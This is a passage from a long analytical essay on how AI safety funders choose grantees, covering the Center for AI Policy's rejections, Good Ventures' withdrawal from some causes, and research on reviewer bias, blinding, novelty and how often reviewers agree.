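| Track record | The lobbying record, better than expected but not strong enough |
| Strategic judgement | None that he could find |
| Awareness of the project's risks | None |
| Cost-effectiveness | Possibly the same "imperfect match" |
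| Scale | None |

He asked whether an "imperfect match" meant a score of two out of five or four out of five, and how well other grantees' strengths matched their activities. His reading is a little harsh, because doubts about political aptitude could easily fall under strategic judgement. But the main reason for the refusal, a special bar for lobbying organisations, isn't among the six considerations. Open Philanthropy broke no promise, since it had called its list non-exhaustive. CAIP had both the public standard and a written explanation, but still couldn't show that the standard had been misapplied.

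In the letter, Open Philanthropy said it thought CAIP was good at developing policy ideas and, to some extent, at educating policymakers, and pointed out that an ordinary charity could do both. CAIP could perhaps have taken the hint and won a grant by becoming a think tank, but its founders had started it to ask Congress for specific laws. Critics of written criteria worry about this kind of steering, which in this case came in a private email.

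### A rubric with written exceptions

Green-Lowe had spent five years at HomeBase, an organisation that ran yearly grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. A programme that moved people into housing could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 2 for raising their incomes. For criteria that couldn't be measured by counting, independent judges decided which parts of a detailed description the programme had met. HomeBase averaged the judges' ratings and then published every score. Federal law required this procedure.

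Green-Lowe wanted AI safety funders to choose their factors, give each a weight, score every proposal and add up the points. Grantmakers could depart from the total if they wrote down why. He thought this would stop them from drifting towards whatever felt familiar, which he suspected was research. Using LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies, he estimated that the five largest funders had the equivalent of 19 researchers and 5 political advocates working on AI safety grants. He had to guess at some of the weights in this count, and he classed recent graduates as researchers.

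He also estimated the cost. Open Philanthropy was giving more than $100 million a year to AI governance, and foundations typically spend 11 to 15 percent of their giving on administration. At those rates, 5 percent of its administrative budget would be $550,000 to $750,000 a year, enough to pay a few people to work only on rubrics.

One of Green-Lowe's examples is Ability Central, a foundation that supports people with disabilities. It gave five times as many points for having disabled people in an applicant's leadership as for showing that the project was needed. Green-Lowe thought this was a mistake. He could say so only because the foundation had published the weights in its rubric, and nobody could make the equivalent criticism of Longview.

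The comparison with homelessness is weaker because a county can count apartments within a year, whereas AI governance funders, as Green-Lowe himself argued, get so little feedback that they can hardly learn which of their methods work. For the same reason, they couldn't learn whether a meeting with a congressional office deserves three points or eight. His rubric would make a funder's priorities visible but not more accurate. Seeing those priorities would still have been of some use to CAIP. Green-Lowe said that if he had known in 2023 what donors expected, he might have turned the work down or changed CAIP's plans, and he put the potential saving at $2 million.

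Written exceptions carry over to technical research better than the points do. An unusual theoretical proposal could score badly and still win a grant if one grantmaker explained why the score was misleading. But a grantmaker could also reject a high-scoring proposal this way, and the applicant would need to see the explanation to dispute it. Green-Lowe didn't insist that funders share these explanations. He said he would expect nothing more from a funder that published its criteria and told applicants their scores.

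### The grantmakers' replies

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that advocacy groups would game any published target. A group scored on its meetings with Congress, for example, could book hundreds of them with staffers who have no influence. This is another example of Goodhart's law. Green-Lowe answered that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and that restaurants don't cheat a food inspector's checklist because the easiest way to look clean is to clean. But a clean kitchen directly makes food safer, whereas a meeting is many steps away from a law. Someone would also have to judge each meeting's quality, which would bring back the grantmaker's discretion. The risk of gaming is a decent argument against rigid numerical targets, but it doesn't explain why Longview couldn't tell CAIP afterwards which weakness had counted most.

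A second reply concerned cost-effectiveness. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had once suggested to Green-Lowe that funders could compare projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 of them. By 2025 the manager had come to think such estimates were very hard to get right, so grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best qualitative guesses. He believed most other grantmakers agreed.

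Green-Lowe thought that even rough numbers would reveal order-of-magnitude differences. In an invented example, a grantmaker thinks $2 million would avert between 1 and 100 micro-dooms if given to a lobbying group, and between 3 and 30 if given to a research group. He couldn't choose between the groups from these ranges, so the manager is probably right about most close decisions. Writing the ranges down would still be useful, because it would show that something else, such as his opinion of the staff, had decided the grant.

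As a fallback, Green-Lowe argued that if funders can't estimate even the order of magnitude of a project's value, they might as well fund every plausible project in the most effective category, which he believed was advocacy. This doesn't work, because someone who can't estimate the value of individual projects can't say which category is the most effective either.

Oliver Habryka raised the shortage of staff, saying that few competent people want to be full-time grantmakers. Many would do it for about ten hours a week, he said, but a funder has to spend as long vetting them as it would a full-time hire and gets only a fraction of an employee. He added that fear of looking corrupt keeps salaries down. Green-Lowe asked why funders couldn't hire career grantmakers from ordinary foundations to check budgets and performance targets, and leave the technical questions to part-time advisers. The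 shortage continued, and in May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander commented on a post called *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He recalled responding to an earlier version by asking what stopped charities from hiring some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for them.

A lack of staff is a good excuse for sending form letters but a much weaker one for having no written criteria. A funder needs to write criteria only once, and could then save time by receiving fewer badly aimed applications. However, the people able to write good criteria are presumably the busiest.

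Another manager at the Long-Term Future Fund gave the bluntest reply. When Green-Lowe asked whether the fund had formal criteria, the manager doubted that there was "a single functional fund in the world" that did. Taken literally, this is false, because the county competitions had formal criteria, as did the Alignment Project, which opened a month after Green-Lowe's post. He made a better point when he added that his fund deliberately employs people with different principles, so no single list could describe how it decides. A list they could all accept might well exclude projects that only one of them would champion.

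Green-Lowe answered this too, suggesting that each grantmaker could publish personal criteria. The manager had written a lot about his principles in comments on various websites, but he said they would be "kind of a pain to stitch together". If collecting them would be a pain for him, it would be much harder for an applicant, who wouldn't even know which manager would read her proposal. Of all Green-Lowe's suggestions, this one would probably help heterodox researchers most, because it would show them whom to approach without forcing the managers to agree.

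### Whether CAIP deserved the money

The funders may still have been right about CAIP. In September 2025 another former employee published *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, which accepted that CAIP was partly to blame. Several people who knew the funding world had told the former employee that CAIP's own failings explained most of its trouble. It had hired too quickly, some employees didn't suit their jobs, and two members of the founding team had left early. Other advocacy groups had started without obvious difficulty raising money.

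The author had little to do with CAIP's fundraising and hoped to help start a successor, so this account isn't neutral either. The author still blames the funders for setting the bar too high, and the author's best guess is that 2.5 percent of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy, with a range of 1 to 15 percent. But the author, a former employee, began the post believing that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy, changed position after talking to people, and had no obvious reason to invent that change.

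If Open Philanthropy was really worried about CAIP's hiring and departures, "imperfect match" was a tactful way to put it, and Green-Lowe may never have had the chance to answer that objection. A rubric that scored management might have made Open Philanthropy state the objection openly. But a kind grantmaker might instead have given CAIP three out of five for management without explaining the score.

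Some of the complaint extends to technical work. During an urgent fundraising campaign, Apart Research, which runs AI safety research programmes, wrote that it had been unlucky with the depth of Open Philanthropy's reviews and had missed the chance to respond to the funder's uncertainties. Unlike CAIP, Apart had received grants, so even a successful applicant can have trouble finding out what doubts a funder has.

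### Good Ventures' withdrawal

A grantee can also lose its funding for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. In June 2024 Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving. It had already notified the grantees immediately affected, and it told them that the decision didn't reflect the value of their work. Its leaders felt stretched too thin to engage properly with so many strategies. Good Ventures also said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

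Neither organisation published a list of what it was dropping, as *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* noted a few months later. Readers had to assemble one from emails and each other's comments. It eventually included wild animal, shrimp and insect welfare, and research on whether AI systems could have moral status.

Habryka also learned that Good Ventures would no longer support his own organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the website LessWrong. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records $2.96 million for Lightcone over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong and new projects. Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us* quotes Lightcone's understanding of the new policy, which was that Good Ventures would reject almost any project that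 helped build the "rationality" community around LessWrong, even if this was a small part of the project's work and the project had a strong case on other grounds. Lightcone found the policy's exact limits "confusing and unclear".

In the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*, Habryka said that he had worked out the policy from an email and word of mouth, and that it was closer to a blacklist of methods and associations than a shorter list of priorities. Dustin Moskovitz, who provided the money, replied that every area he funded also required energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. Letting somebody else choose the grants wouldn't free him of these demands, he said, because people held him responsible anyway. He said that many people in San Francisco, for example, blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney he hadn't voted for,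 because a group he had funded in 2019 for unrelated work later backed the man.

Moskovitz refused to explain particular decisions because he expected people to fight over every detail he released. "So I'll choose to be less legible instead," he wrote. Few donors have argued so frankly against publishing their criteria. He had some evidence for his view, since people were disputing the borders of the policy in the thread and in private messages to him. But they had not seen the policy, and part of the dispute was about what it said, which a published list would have settled.

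Moskovitz also accepted Habryka's report that his decisions had a chilling effect on Open Philanthropy's staff, and said he hadn't intended it. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka suggested that staff couldn't easily argue for exceptions with Good Ventures, so a project had to be obviously safe for the donors' reputation, not just safe. The hosts described the episode as one-sided. If he is right, though, an unpublished rule can influence a field more than a published one, because people who don't know exactly what it forbids also avoid projects it would allow.

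Outsiders did get funders to disclose some information. In the answers to the question about lost funding, one person repeated Habryka's claim that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund anything even slightly right of centre. Someone in a senior position replied "This is false" and gave no evidence. In another discussion, a reader noticed that an Open Philanthropy grantmaker had described what his team recommended but not what Good Ventures would fund. The grantmaker then confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said this exclusion had fuzzy boundaries and was much narrower than Habryka claimed, and that other donors had millions available for such work. Habryka had overstated the exclusion, but it existed, and a conservative policy group reading only the governance call would not have known about it.

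In October 2025 Good Ventures became open again to funding, case by case, research on AI systems' moral status and a wider range of right-of-centre policy work. There is no public explanation linking the change to anyone's arguments.

Open Philanthropy's published criteria couldn't have protected the grantees who lost funding. The criteria described what its staff would recommend, and Moskovitz wrote that he no longer trusted the staff's judgement enough to accept their recommendations by default. A project could meet every criterion in the call and still lose its funding because the donor didn't want to be held responsible for it.

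### Fear of losing funding

Most of Moskovitz's critics were named and had institutional backing, but Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp described people who were afraid to speak at all. In 2021 they published *Democratising Risk*, a paper that criticised the methods and assumptions of research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). More than 20 people reviewed it, and the published version was the 28th.

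Cremer wrote that she and her co-author lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. She said some senior scholars tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. In private, they warned that anyone who criticised central figures in effective altruism might be unable to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked the pair for saying things they wouldn't dare to write themselves.

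Cremer and Kemp wanted effective altruism to break up its big funding bodies, so the story helped their argument. But Cremer said they didn't know whether the fears were justified, and she gave no example of a funder punishing a critic. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, responded warmly and offered to help find funding for such critical work. Cremer's account is good evidence that some people were afraid, but it provides no evidence that funders retaliated.

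The fear matters even if it was mistaken, because it can lead a scholar to drop a critical paper to protect next year's grant, and the funder may never know. A published criterion might reassure her a little, for example by stating that disagreement with the funder doesn't count against an applicant. Open Philanthropy came close to this in its governance call, where it wrote that it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. A nervous applicant would probably want to see a few prominent critics win grants before she believed the statement.

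### Has an applicant ever won by citing a criterion?

There seems to be no public case of an applicant getting an AI safety funder to reverse a rejection, or to change the terms of a later call, by showing that the funder had departed from a published criterion. Such cases should exist if written criteria give heterodox researchers something to appeal to.

CAIP itself may come closest. Open Philanthropy thanked CAIP for information sent over several months and admitted that CAIP's lobbying record was better than it had first thought. Green-Lowe's evidence changed the funder's view of CAIP's track record, one of the six considerations, but not enough to change the decision.

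Green-Lowe had less success with the Long-Term Future Fund. One manager worried that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might kill everyone, and that it would sacrifice honesty to gain influence. Green-Lowe cited three articles in which CAIP had stated the extreme risk openly, but the manager didn't respond to them directly. There was no published standard for how advocates should talk about risk, so the two had no agreed way to judge whether the articles addressed the manager's concern.

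Critics have been more successful at getting unwritten standards disclosed. A 2022 discussion of the same fund's record on policy work revealed that it held projects involving policymakers to a much higher bar than others. The fund also usually consulted no more than one or two outside experts, and in policy and biological risk, a negative opinion from one of them would probably lead to an application's rejection. One participant suggested naming these experts, or at least asking whether they would mind being named. When CAIP applied two years later, its rejection letter didn't mention a special bar for policy work.

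Reputation also affects who gets an answer from funders. The LessWrong user ete, who wrote *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* in late 2025, had helped projects raise a total of about $2 million. After ete faulted Open Philanthropy for relying on credentials, ete had a call with one of its grantmakers that both sides seem to have found productive, and expected another. Longview, which ete had faulted for secrecy, offered more information to people considering large donations. CAIP, by contrast, had asked Longview for money and received a few polite paragraphs in reply.

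The review also shows how public criticism can help the critic learn. Ete complained that the S-Process suited organisations better than individuals. Someone who worked on it replied that about four individuals had received money in the latest round, and that speculation grants already did much of what ete wanted. Ete welcomed the speculation grants but objected that they still required a burdensome application and committed the fund to a full evaluation. Ete also proposed that Open Philanthropy publish the grants that its staff thought worthwhile but its main donor wouldn't fund, so that other donors could fund them. This would have helped after Good Ventures' withdrawal.

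### What complaints can show

There seems to be no systematic public survey of the people these funders have rejected. The question about Good Ventures' withdrawal was a kind of informal survey, but it drew few answers. One came from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which had lost funding for its work on invertebrates and wild animals and had replaced only part of that funding.

Counting public complaints would be a poor way to measure how often a funder treats applicants unfairly, because people may complain less about a funder they fear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two funders each reject 500 people, and that the first treats 25 of them unfairly and the second 100. If 8 percent of the people the first funder wronged complain in public, it gets two complaints. If people fear the second funder more, and only 2 percent of those it wronged complain, it also gets two, though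 it wronged four times as many people.

Individual complaints can show what funders do, but not how often they do it. Whatever Green-Lowe hoped to gain by publishing Open Philanthropy's letter, it proves that a funder with published considerations can reject an applicant without saying how it applied them. Admissions by the funders themselves deserve the most weight. Moskovitz conceded a chilling effect and a fund manager said there were no universal criteria, and neither had a reason to say so without believing it. The complaints also can't establish whether CAIP would have received a grant from a funder that scored it on a rubric.

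The people who complained are also unusual. Green-Lowe had a Harvard law degree and a staff of ten, Habryka runs the website where many of these arguments take place, and Cremer and Kemp were academics with a published paper. An unknown researcher with an odd theory of agency who gets form rejections from three funders has no audience and good reason to keep quiet until the next round. Written criteria are supposed to help such researchers, but the public disputes contain almost nothing about how they fare.

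## Experiments and statistical studies of criteria and reputation

Researchers have studied how often evaluators favour people they know, and whether a rubric stops them, in hiring, publishing, medical research and company pay, where there are many similar decisions to compare. Public complaints about funders can't answer either question. Hardly any of the research covers AI safety, so it applies there only as far as a grantmaker reading alignment proposals resembles a professor scoring medical fellowships or a manager awarding bonuses.

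### Choosing the criteria first

A grantmaker who likes an applicant can shift the standard in the applicant's favor without noticing. Track record starts to seem decisive if the applicant has famous papers and a vague plan, whereas the plan seems to matter most if it is superb and the applicant has no papers.

In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to evaluate candidates for police chief. Some candidates were streetwise and others had more formal education, and the experimenters varied whether a man or a woman had each profile. Participants saw men and women with the same profile as having the same strengths, but they rated education as more important when the male candidate had it. In a similar experiment about a professorship in women's studies, participants adjusted the criteria in favour of women. In a third experiment, participants who had to decide how much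 each qualification mattered before they learned the candidate's sex didn't discriminate.

This is good evidence for only part of the first of the five conditions for binding criteria. The participants committed themselves to criteria without publishing them, so a funder could get the same benefit from a private rubric written before it opened the applications. Publishing the rubric would only let outsiders check that the funder had done so. The candidates' qualifications were also plain facts, whereas a grant reviewer with fixed weights can still favour a friend when scoring novelty.

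Vague statements about merit may even increase bias. In three experiments by Castilla and Benard (2010), 445 people with managerial experience recommended rewards for fictional employees. They gave a man a larger bonus than an equally rated woman when the company's stated values emphasised merit, but did not favour him when the values emphasised other things. A funder's general promise to support whatever has the highest expected impact is more like those stated values than like the criteria in Uhlmann and Cohen's third experiment.

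### Famous and unknown names

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua for a journal, and varied which author's name they saw. Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had about 54,000 citations, and Inoua, his former student, had 42. Both also worked on the experiment.

The author's name affected who was willing to review the paper. *Pandora's Box* reports that 38.5 percent of those invited agreed when they saw Smith's name and 28.5 percent when they saw Inoua's. To compare the verdicts fairly, the experimenters took people who had agreed without seeing a name and randomly assigned them one of three versions of the paper. Of these reviewers, 23 percent recommended rejection when they saw only Smith's name, 48 percent when they saw no name, and 65 percent when they saw only Inoua's.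 Compared with anonymity, Smith's name lowered the share recommending rejection by 25 percentage points and Inoua's raised it by 17.

The experiment used one paper and an extreme contrast in fame, so the gap would probably be smaller between a well-known alignment researcher and an ordinary one. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* offers broader but weaker evidence from 71 computer science conferences and 21,535 articles. After adjusting for a conference's size, age and reputation, newcomers had a smaller share of its articles if reviewers could see authors' names. But conferences choose their own rules, and those that hide names may differ in other ways.

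Grant reviewers have a better reason to look at names than Huber's reviewers did, because they are judging a plan, and someone who has finished three projects is more likely to finish a fourth. This also makes it hard to tell a sensible use of reputation from an unfair one. A funder could have reviewers score the idea before they see the applicant's name. The Alignment Project's short expressions of interest would have suited this approach. In a field this small, reviewers would guess who many of the applicants were, but they would fail to identify the unknown applicants, whom names hurt most.

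Trusted-adviser funding can't use this remedy, because an adviser who vouches for someone has to know who it is.

### Novel proposals

Hiding names didn't protect very novel ideas in a grant competition at a US medical school. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) redesigned the competition, recruited 142 of the school's researchers as reviewers, and randomly gave each of them 15 of 150 short proposals on endocrine disease. The reviewers saw no names and didn't confer. They answered one question, rating each proposal's impact on "disease care, patients, or research" from 1 to 10. This written impact criterion is about as loose as most of those in AI safety calls.

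To measure novelty, the experimenters had a librarian tag every proposal with standard medical keywords, then calculated what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in earlier research. Going from the least to the most novel proposal lowered the estimated score by 2.67 points, about one standard deviation of all the scores. This estimate uses only the 689 scores, out of 2,130, for proposals from inside the university, because the experimenters could adjust only these for the applicant's publications and citations.

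The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty for novelty. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. Reviewers seem to like proposals that add something new to a familiar approach and to distrust those that abandon it.

Nobody can randomly make a proposal more novel while keeping everything else the same, and Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that very novel research may actually be worse on average. If so, the reviewers were right to give it lower scores. A funder looking for rare, enormous successes could still want to fund it, but would have to ask reviewers how good the project would be if it worked, as well as how much impact they expected.

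The S-Process lets a single enthusiast fund a project, which helps unusual research only if evaluators disagree about it. But Boudreau and colleagues found no wider spread of scores for the most novel proposals. Since those proposals also scored lower on average, they would have fewer enthusiasts than ordinary ones. AI safety may be different, since its researchers presumably disagree more about fundamentals than endocrinologists do.

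The medical school's reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, scoring the closest about one point lower than the most distant. Critics of AI safety funders usually fear the opposite, that advisers will favour research like their own. Boudreau and colleagues contrast their result with Li's study of committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, where proposals that cited a committee member were more likely to win a grant. Those committees knew the applicants' names and discussed the proposals together, so they more closely resemble a group of trusted advisers. Li also found that the committees' decisions on these proposals matched later citations more closely, which suggests that familiarity gave the committees better information as well as leading to favouritism.

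*Is novel research worth doing?* found little connection between a paper's novelty and reviewers' recommendations at 49 journals, though physics reviewers preferred papers that were both novel and conventional. More novel papers also received more citations in their first year. These findings may not apply to grant proposals, because grant reviewers have to imagine the results that a submitted paper already contains. They are likely to find that harder the stranger the idea is.

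### How much reviewers agree

A criterion can't constrain a funder much if two honest reviewers apply it to the same proposal and reach different answers. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018) reports a study in which 43 expert reviewers followed the NIH's procedures and instructions to assess 25 real applications. On average, two scores for the same application were no more alike than two scores for different applications. Reviewers who listed similar numbers of strengths and weaknesses also gave quite different scores.

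This result is less damning than it sounds, because the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, and reviewers agree less when the bad proposals are missing. For example, if true quality has a variance of 1 across all applications and reviewers' errors have a variance of 2, quality accounts for a third of the variation in scores. If quality follows a bell curve and the same, equally competent reviewers see only the best sixth of applications, the variance in quality falls to about 0.2, and quality accounts for only 0.2/2.2, or 9 percent, of the variation in scores.

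Funders often face this situation, because the hard choices are among the good proposals. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding 81 to 82 percent of the time for the weaker applications, but only 33 to 35 percent of the time for the top ones. If written criteria only set a minimum, as the Alignment Project's may have done, they mostly decide rejections that few people would dispute.

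The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covered a much wider range of applications. It analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. It measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. The correlation averaged 0.50 to 0.65 depending on the funder, below the 0.75 usually considered good.

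Hesselberg and colleagues also looked for the sources of disagreement among reviewers. Reviewers' lasting habits, such as being generally harsh, accounted for only 3.1 percent of it, so a funder would gain little by removing its strictest reviewers. Hand-picked specialists disagreed slightly more than general panel members. The researchers think that clearer criteria and more structured forms are among the better remedies, but they expect only small gains. This is their interpretation of the pattern, as they didn't compare clear criteria with vague ones. Since 2019, three of the four funders have used the same three criteria: excellence, impact and implementation.

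More reviewers would help. If a single reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Hesselberg and colleagues cite an inter-rater reliability of 0.26 for a single reviewer at the Austrian Science Fund. Averaging the scores of three such reviewers would raise reliability to 0.51, and it would take nine to pass 0.75. To reach that level, an AI safety funder with 800 applications would need 7,200 reviews, in a field with only a few dozen grantmakers.

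Low agreement among reviewers is common but not inevitable. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found very high agreement among the experts who score applications for these European research grants, even before they met to discuss them. It's unclear how much of the difference from other funders comes from the grants' criteria and how much from the applications or the way the researchers measured agreement.

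When reviewers' scores are this noisy, one reviewer's rejection of a heterodox researcher is weak evidence that the next will reject her too, so she should apply elsewhere if another funder has money. But the noise also makes it harder for her to appeal on the merits, because she may show that a reasonable person could have given her a 4 without showing that the reviewer who gave her a 3 was wrong.

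### Personal ties and unequal pay

The best-known study of favouritism in grants, *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997), examined a funder that already had written criteria and numerical scores. Reviewers for the Swedish Medical Research Council rated applicants for postdoctoral fellowships on their competence, methods and the relevance of their proposals. Wennerås and Wold used Sweden's freedom-of-information rules to obtain the scores of 114 applicants from 1995, and compared the competence scores, which ran from 0 to 4, with each applicant's publications.

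An applicant with a personal tie to a member of the committee scored 0.22 points higher than an equally productive applicant without one. Men scored 0.21 points higher than equally productive women. Each advantage raised a score about as much as three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science*. The member with the tie had not scored the applicant, so the extra points came from the other members. This suggests that conflict-of-interest rules like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's remove only part of the problem.

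In *Persistent nepotism in peer-review*, Sandström and Hällsten (2008) examined later applications to the same council. Women now received scores about 10 percent higher than comparable men, but applicants with ties to a reviewer still had an advantage of about 15 percent. The publicity around the first study may have helped end the bias against women, but if so, it did much less to reduce favoritism toward reviewers' friends and colleagues.

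Written criteria failed to prevent favouritism in Sweden, but they made it measurable, because Wennerås and Wold could compare each applicant's competence score with their publication record. Nobody could make that comparison for a donor who asks a few friends what to fund. Wennerås and Wold also had a legal right to see the scores, whereas a private foundation doesn't have to release its scores.

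In *Accounting for the Gap*, Castilla (2015) followed the performance-based pay of almost 9,000 employees at a large private company that began checking its own pay decisions. At first, women, ethnic minorities and employees born outside the United States received smaller rewards than US-born white men with the same performance rating, job and manager, so the bias entered when managers turned ratings into pay. The gap shrank after the company gave senior managers information about pay decisions and made the managers who took those decisions answerable to a committee that monitored them.

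There was no comparison company without the reforms, so something else may have contributed. This is still the most encouraging evidence for the last two of the five conditions, disclosed reasons and independent review. Both operated inside the firm, so a foundation could copy the arrangement without publishing anything. The most similar risk in AI safety is that a proposal scores well and then loses to a less formal consideration, as the Alignment Project's rules allowed.

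A grant funder has fewer decisions to check than a large employer. Suppose 200 of its 800 applicants know someone on its staff and win 24 grants, while the other 600 win 36. The success rates are 12 and 6 percent, a gap about 2.4 times its standard error. A gap that large would seldom arise by chance, but a smaller bias would be hard to detect. The funder would also need scores for every proposal to find out whether the well-connected applicants had written better ones.

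### Funding people and overruling scores

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) provide some of the best evidence for giving researchers more freedom. *Incentives and Creativity* compared 73 scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American foundation, with 393 similarly accomplished scientists who had won early-career prizes. The Institute funds people for years at a time, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The comparison group relied mostly on NIH grants, which had shorter review cycles and outputs defined in advance.

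Judging by the comparison, the Institute's investigators published about 39 percent more papers than they otherwise would have, and nearly twice as many in the top 1 percent by citations. They also moved towards newer topics and had more flops. Supporters of hits-based giving would hope to see this pattern.

However, the study compared ways of treating scientists after selection, and both groups already had excellent records. Its evidence supports long grants with few fixed deliverables, but not informal selection, because a funder could select people by a detailed public rubric and then leave them alone for five years. The study also can't separate the effect of patient funding from the effects of the Institute's prestige and generous budgets. And a policy of trusting people with outstanding records would not help an unknown theorist.

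In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2018), Goldstein and Kearney used internal data from ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy technology, to study how it selects proposals. Outside experts score the proposals, but a programme director can recommend a low-scoring one over a high-scoring one. The directors tended to prefer proposals that divided the experts, especially when at least one expert thought very highly of them. The agency therefore funded more uncertain and creative ideas than it would have by choosing the proposals with the highest average scores.

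ARPA-E's directors had both written scores and discretion, much as Jason Green-Lowe proposed for AI safety grantmakers. The scores are useful even when a director ignores them, because they let researchers see which proposals the director funded despite low scores. But ARPA-E gives its directors a clear mission to take technical risks. A grantmaker who worries about embarrassing a donor could use the same discretion to reject strange proposals that scored well.

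### Agreement among AI safety researchers

The most direct evidence from AI safety comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether AI models can judge research proposals. This required knowing how well people can judge them. Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and recruited 10 AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four researchers scored each question's three proposals from 1 to 5 using a shared rubric, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

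The estimate of 77 percent for human experts applies to 92 pairs of proposals that Baig and colleagues selected for being clear. For each pair, one researcher had to be strongly confident after discussion and had to score the two proposals at least two points apart. A more usual measure of agreement gives 83 percent, but covers only 50 of the pairs. Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, hardly more often than chance. After discussion, agreement across all judgements was 49 percent, so talking didn't help by itself. It helped in the roughly one-fifth of comparisons where a researcher ended up strongly confident, and agreement in those reached 68 percent.

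These figures can be put on the same scale as the studies of public funders. If scores follow a bell curve and there are no ties, two reviewers with reliability *r* agree on the better of two proposals with probability

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

A reliability of 0.26, as in Austria, corresponds to 58 percent agreement. Agreement of 53 percent implies a reliability of about 0.09, and 77 percent implies 0.75. So AI safety researchers reached the usual standard for good reliability only on pairs chosen to be easy.

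Real grantmakers might agree with each other somewhat more than these researchers did. The same model wrote all the proposals, and the experimenters had already filtered out most of the weak ones, which lowers agreement, as it did in Pier's study. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders had slightly less time per proposal in 2026.

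Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and used an AI model to sort the disagreements by cause. The last column of this table is an assessment of what might help a funding applicant in each case.

| Cause of disagreement | Share | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave | 23% | Probably nothing a funder could write down |
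| Different weights for importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Published weights |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Written reasons, which the applicant could correct |
| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% | Written reasons |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | A chance to answer questions |
| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% | A clearer criterion |
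| Other | 19% | Unknown |

Clearer criteria might therefore resolve about 26 percent of the disagreements, and written reasons might resolve another 26 percent by showing that a reviewer had missed a paragraph or a paper. On these numbers, funders that publish criteria but don't promise reasons are omitting something about as useful as the criteria.

Researchers in TASTE judged proposals on topics such as AI control and the oversight of very capable models. The experimenters chose proposals that resembled projects by staff at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute, so the low agreement arose over fairly mainstream empirical work. Experts might agree more about agent foundations if most of them dismissed it.

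Reputation and shared beliefs also seem to matter in the selection of new researchers. MATS, the AI safety research training programme, has circulated *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, an unsigned working analysis of about 2,200 applications for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. MATS asked applicants to rank several AI risks and scored how closely their rankings matched a reference order. Of the best-matching fifth, 15.1 percent made at least one mentor group's list of preferred applicants, against 3.8 percent of the worst-matching fifth. Much of this gap arose before mentors saw the applications. The score can't show whether applicants who match the reference order understand the field better or just agree with the people who run it.

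MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found a similar association for references from inside the field. Mentors listed 19.6 percent of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2 percent of the others, though the applicants with such referees may well have been stronger. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that, among 59 fellows from the previous cohort, knowing whether a fellow had such a referee added nothing to the central reviewers' scores in predicting mentors' later ratings. The sample is small and includes only people who got in, but the result suggests that a funder with decent scores could give less weight to whom the applicant knows.

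### Fairness, novelty and results

Reducing favouritism does not necessarily make a funder more open to unusual ideas. A funder that favours its director's social contacts could still back very unusual projects, while one that has stopped favouring its friends could reject them all. Either might achieve more than the other. The studies measured different outcomes, and few measured more than one.

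| Practice | Less favouritism? | More novel work? | Better results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing to criteria beforehand | Yes, in a laboratory | Not measured | Not measured |
| Hiding names | Yes, rejections of the unknown author's paper fell from 65 to 48 percent | Reviewers still marked down very novel proposals | Not measured |
| Checking managers' decisions inside a firm | Yes, pay gaps shrank | Not measured | Not measured |
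| Letting a programme director overrule scores | Not measured | Yes, more proposals that divided experts | Unclear |
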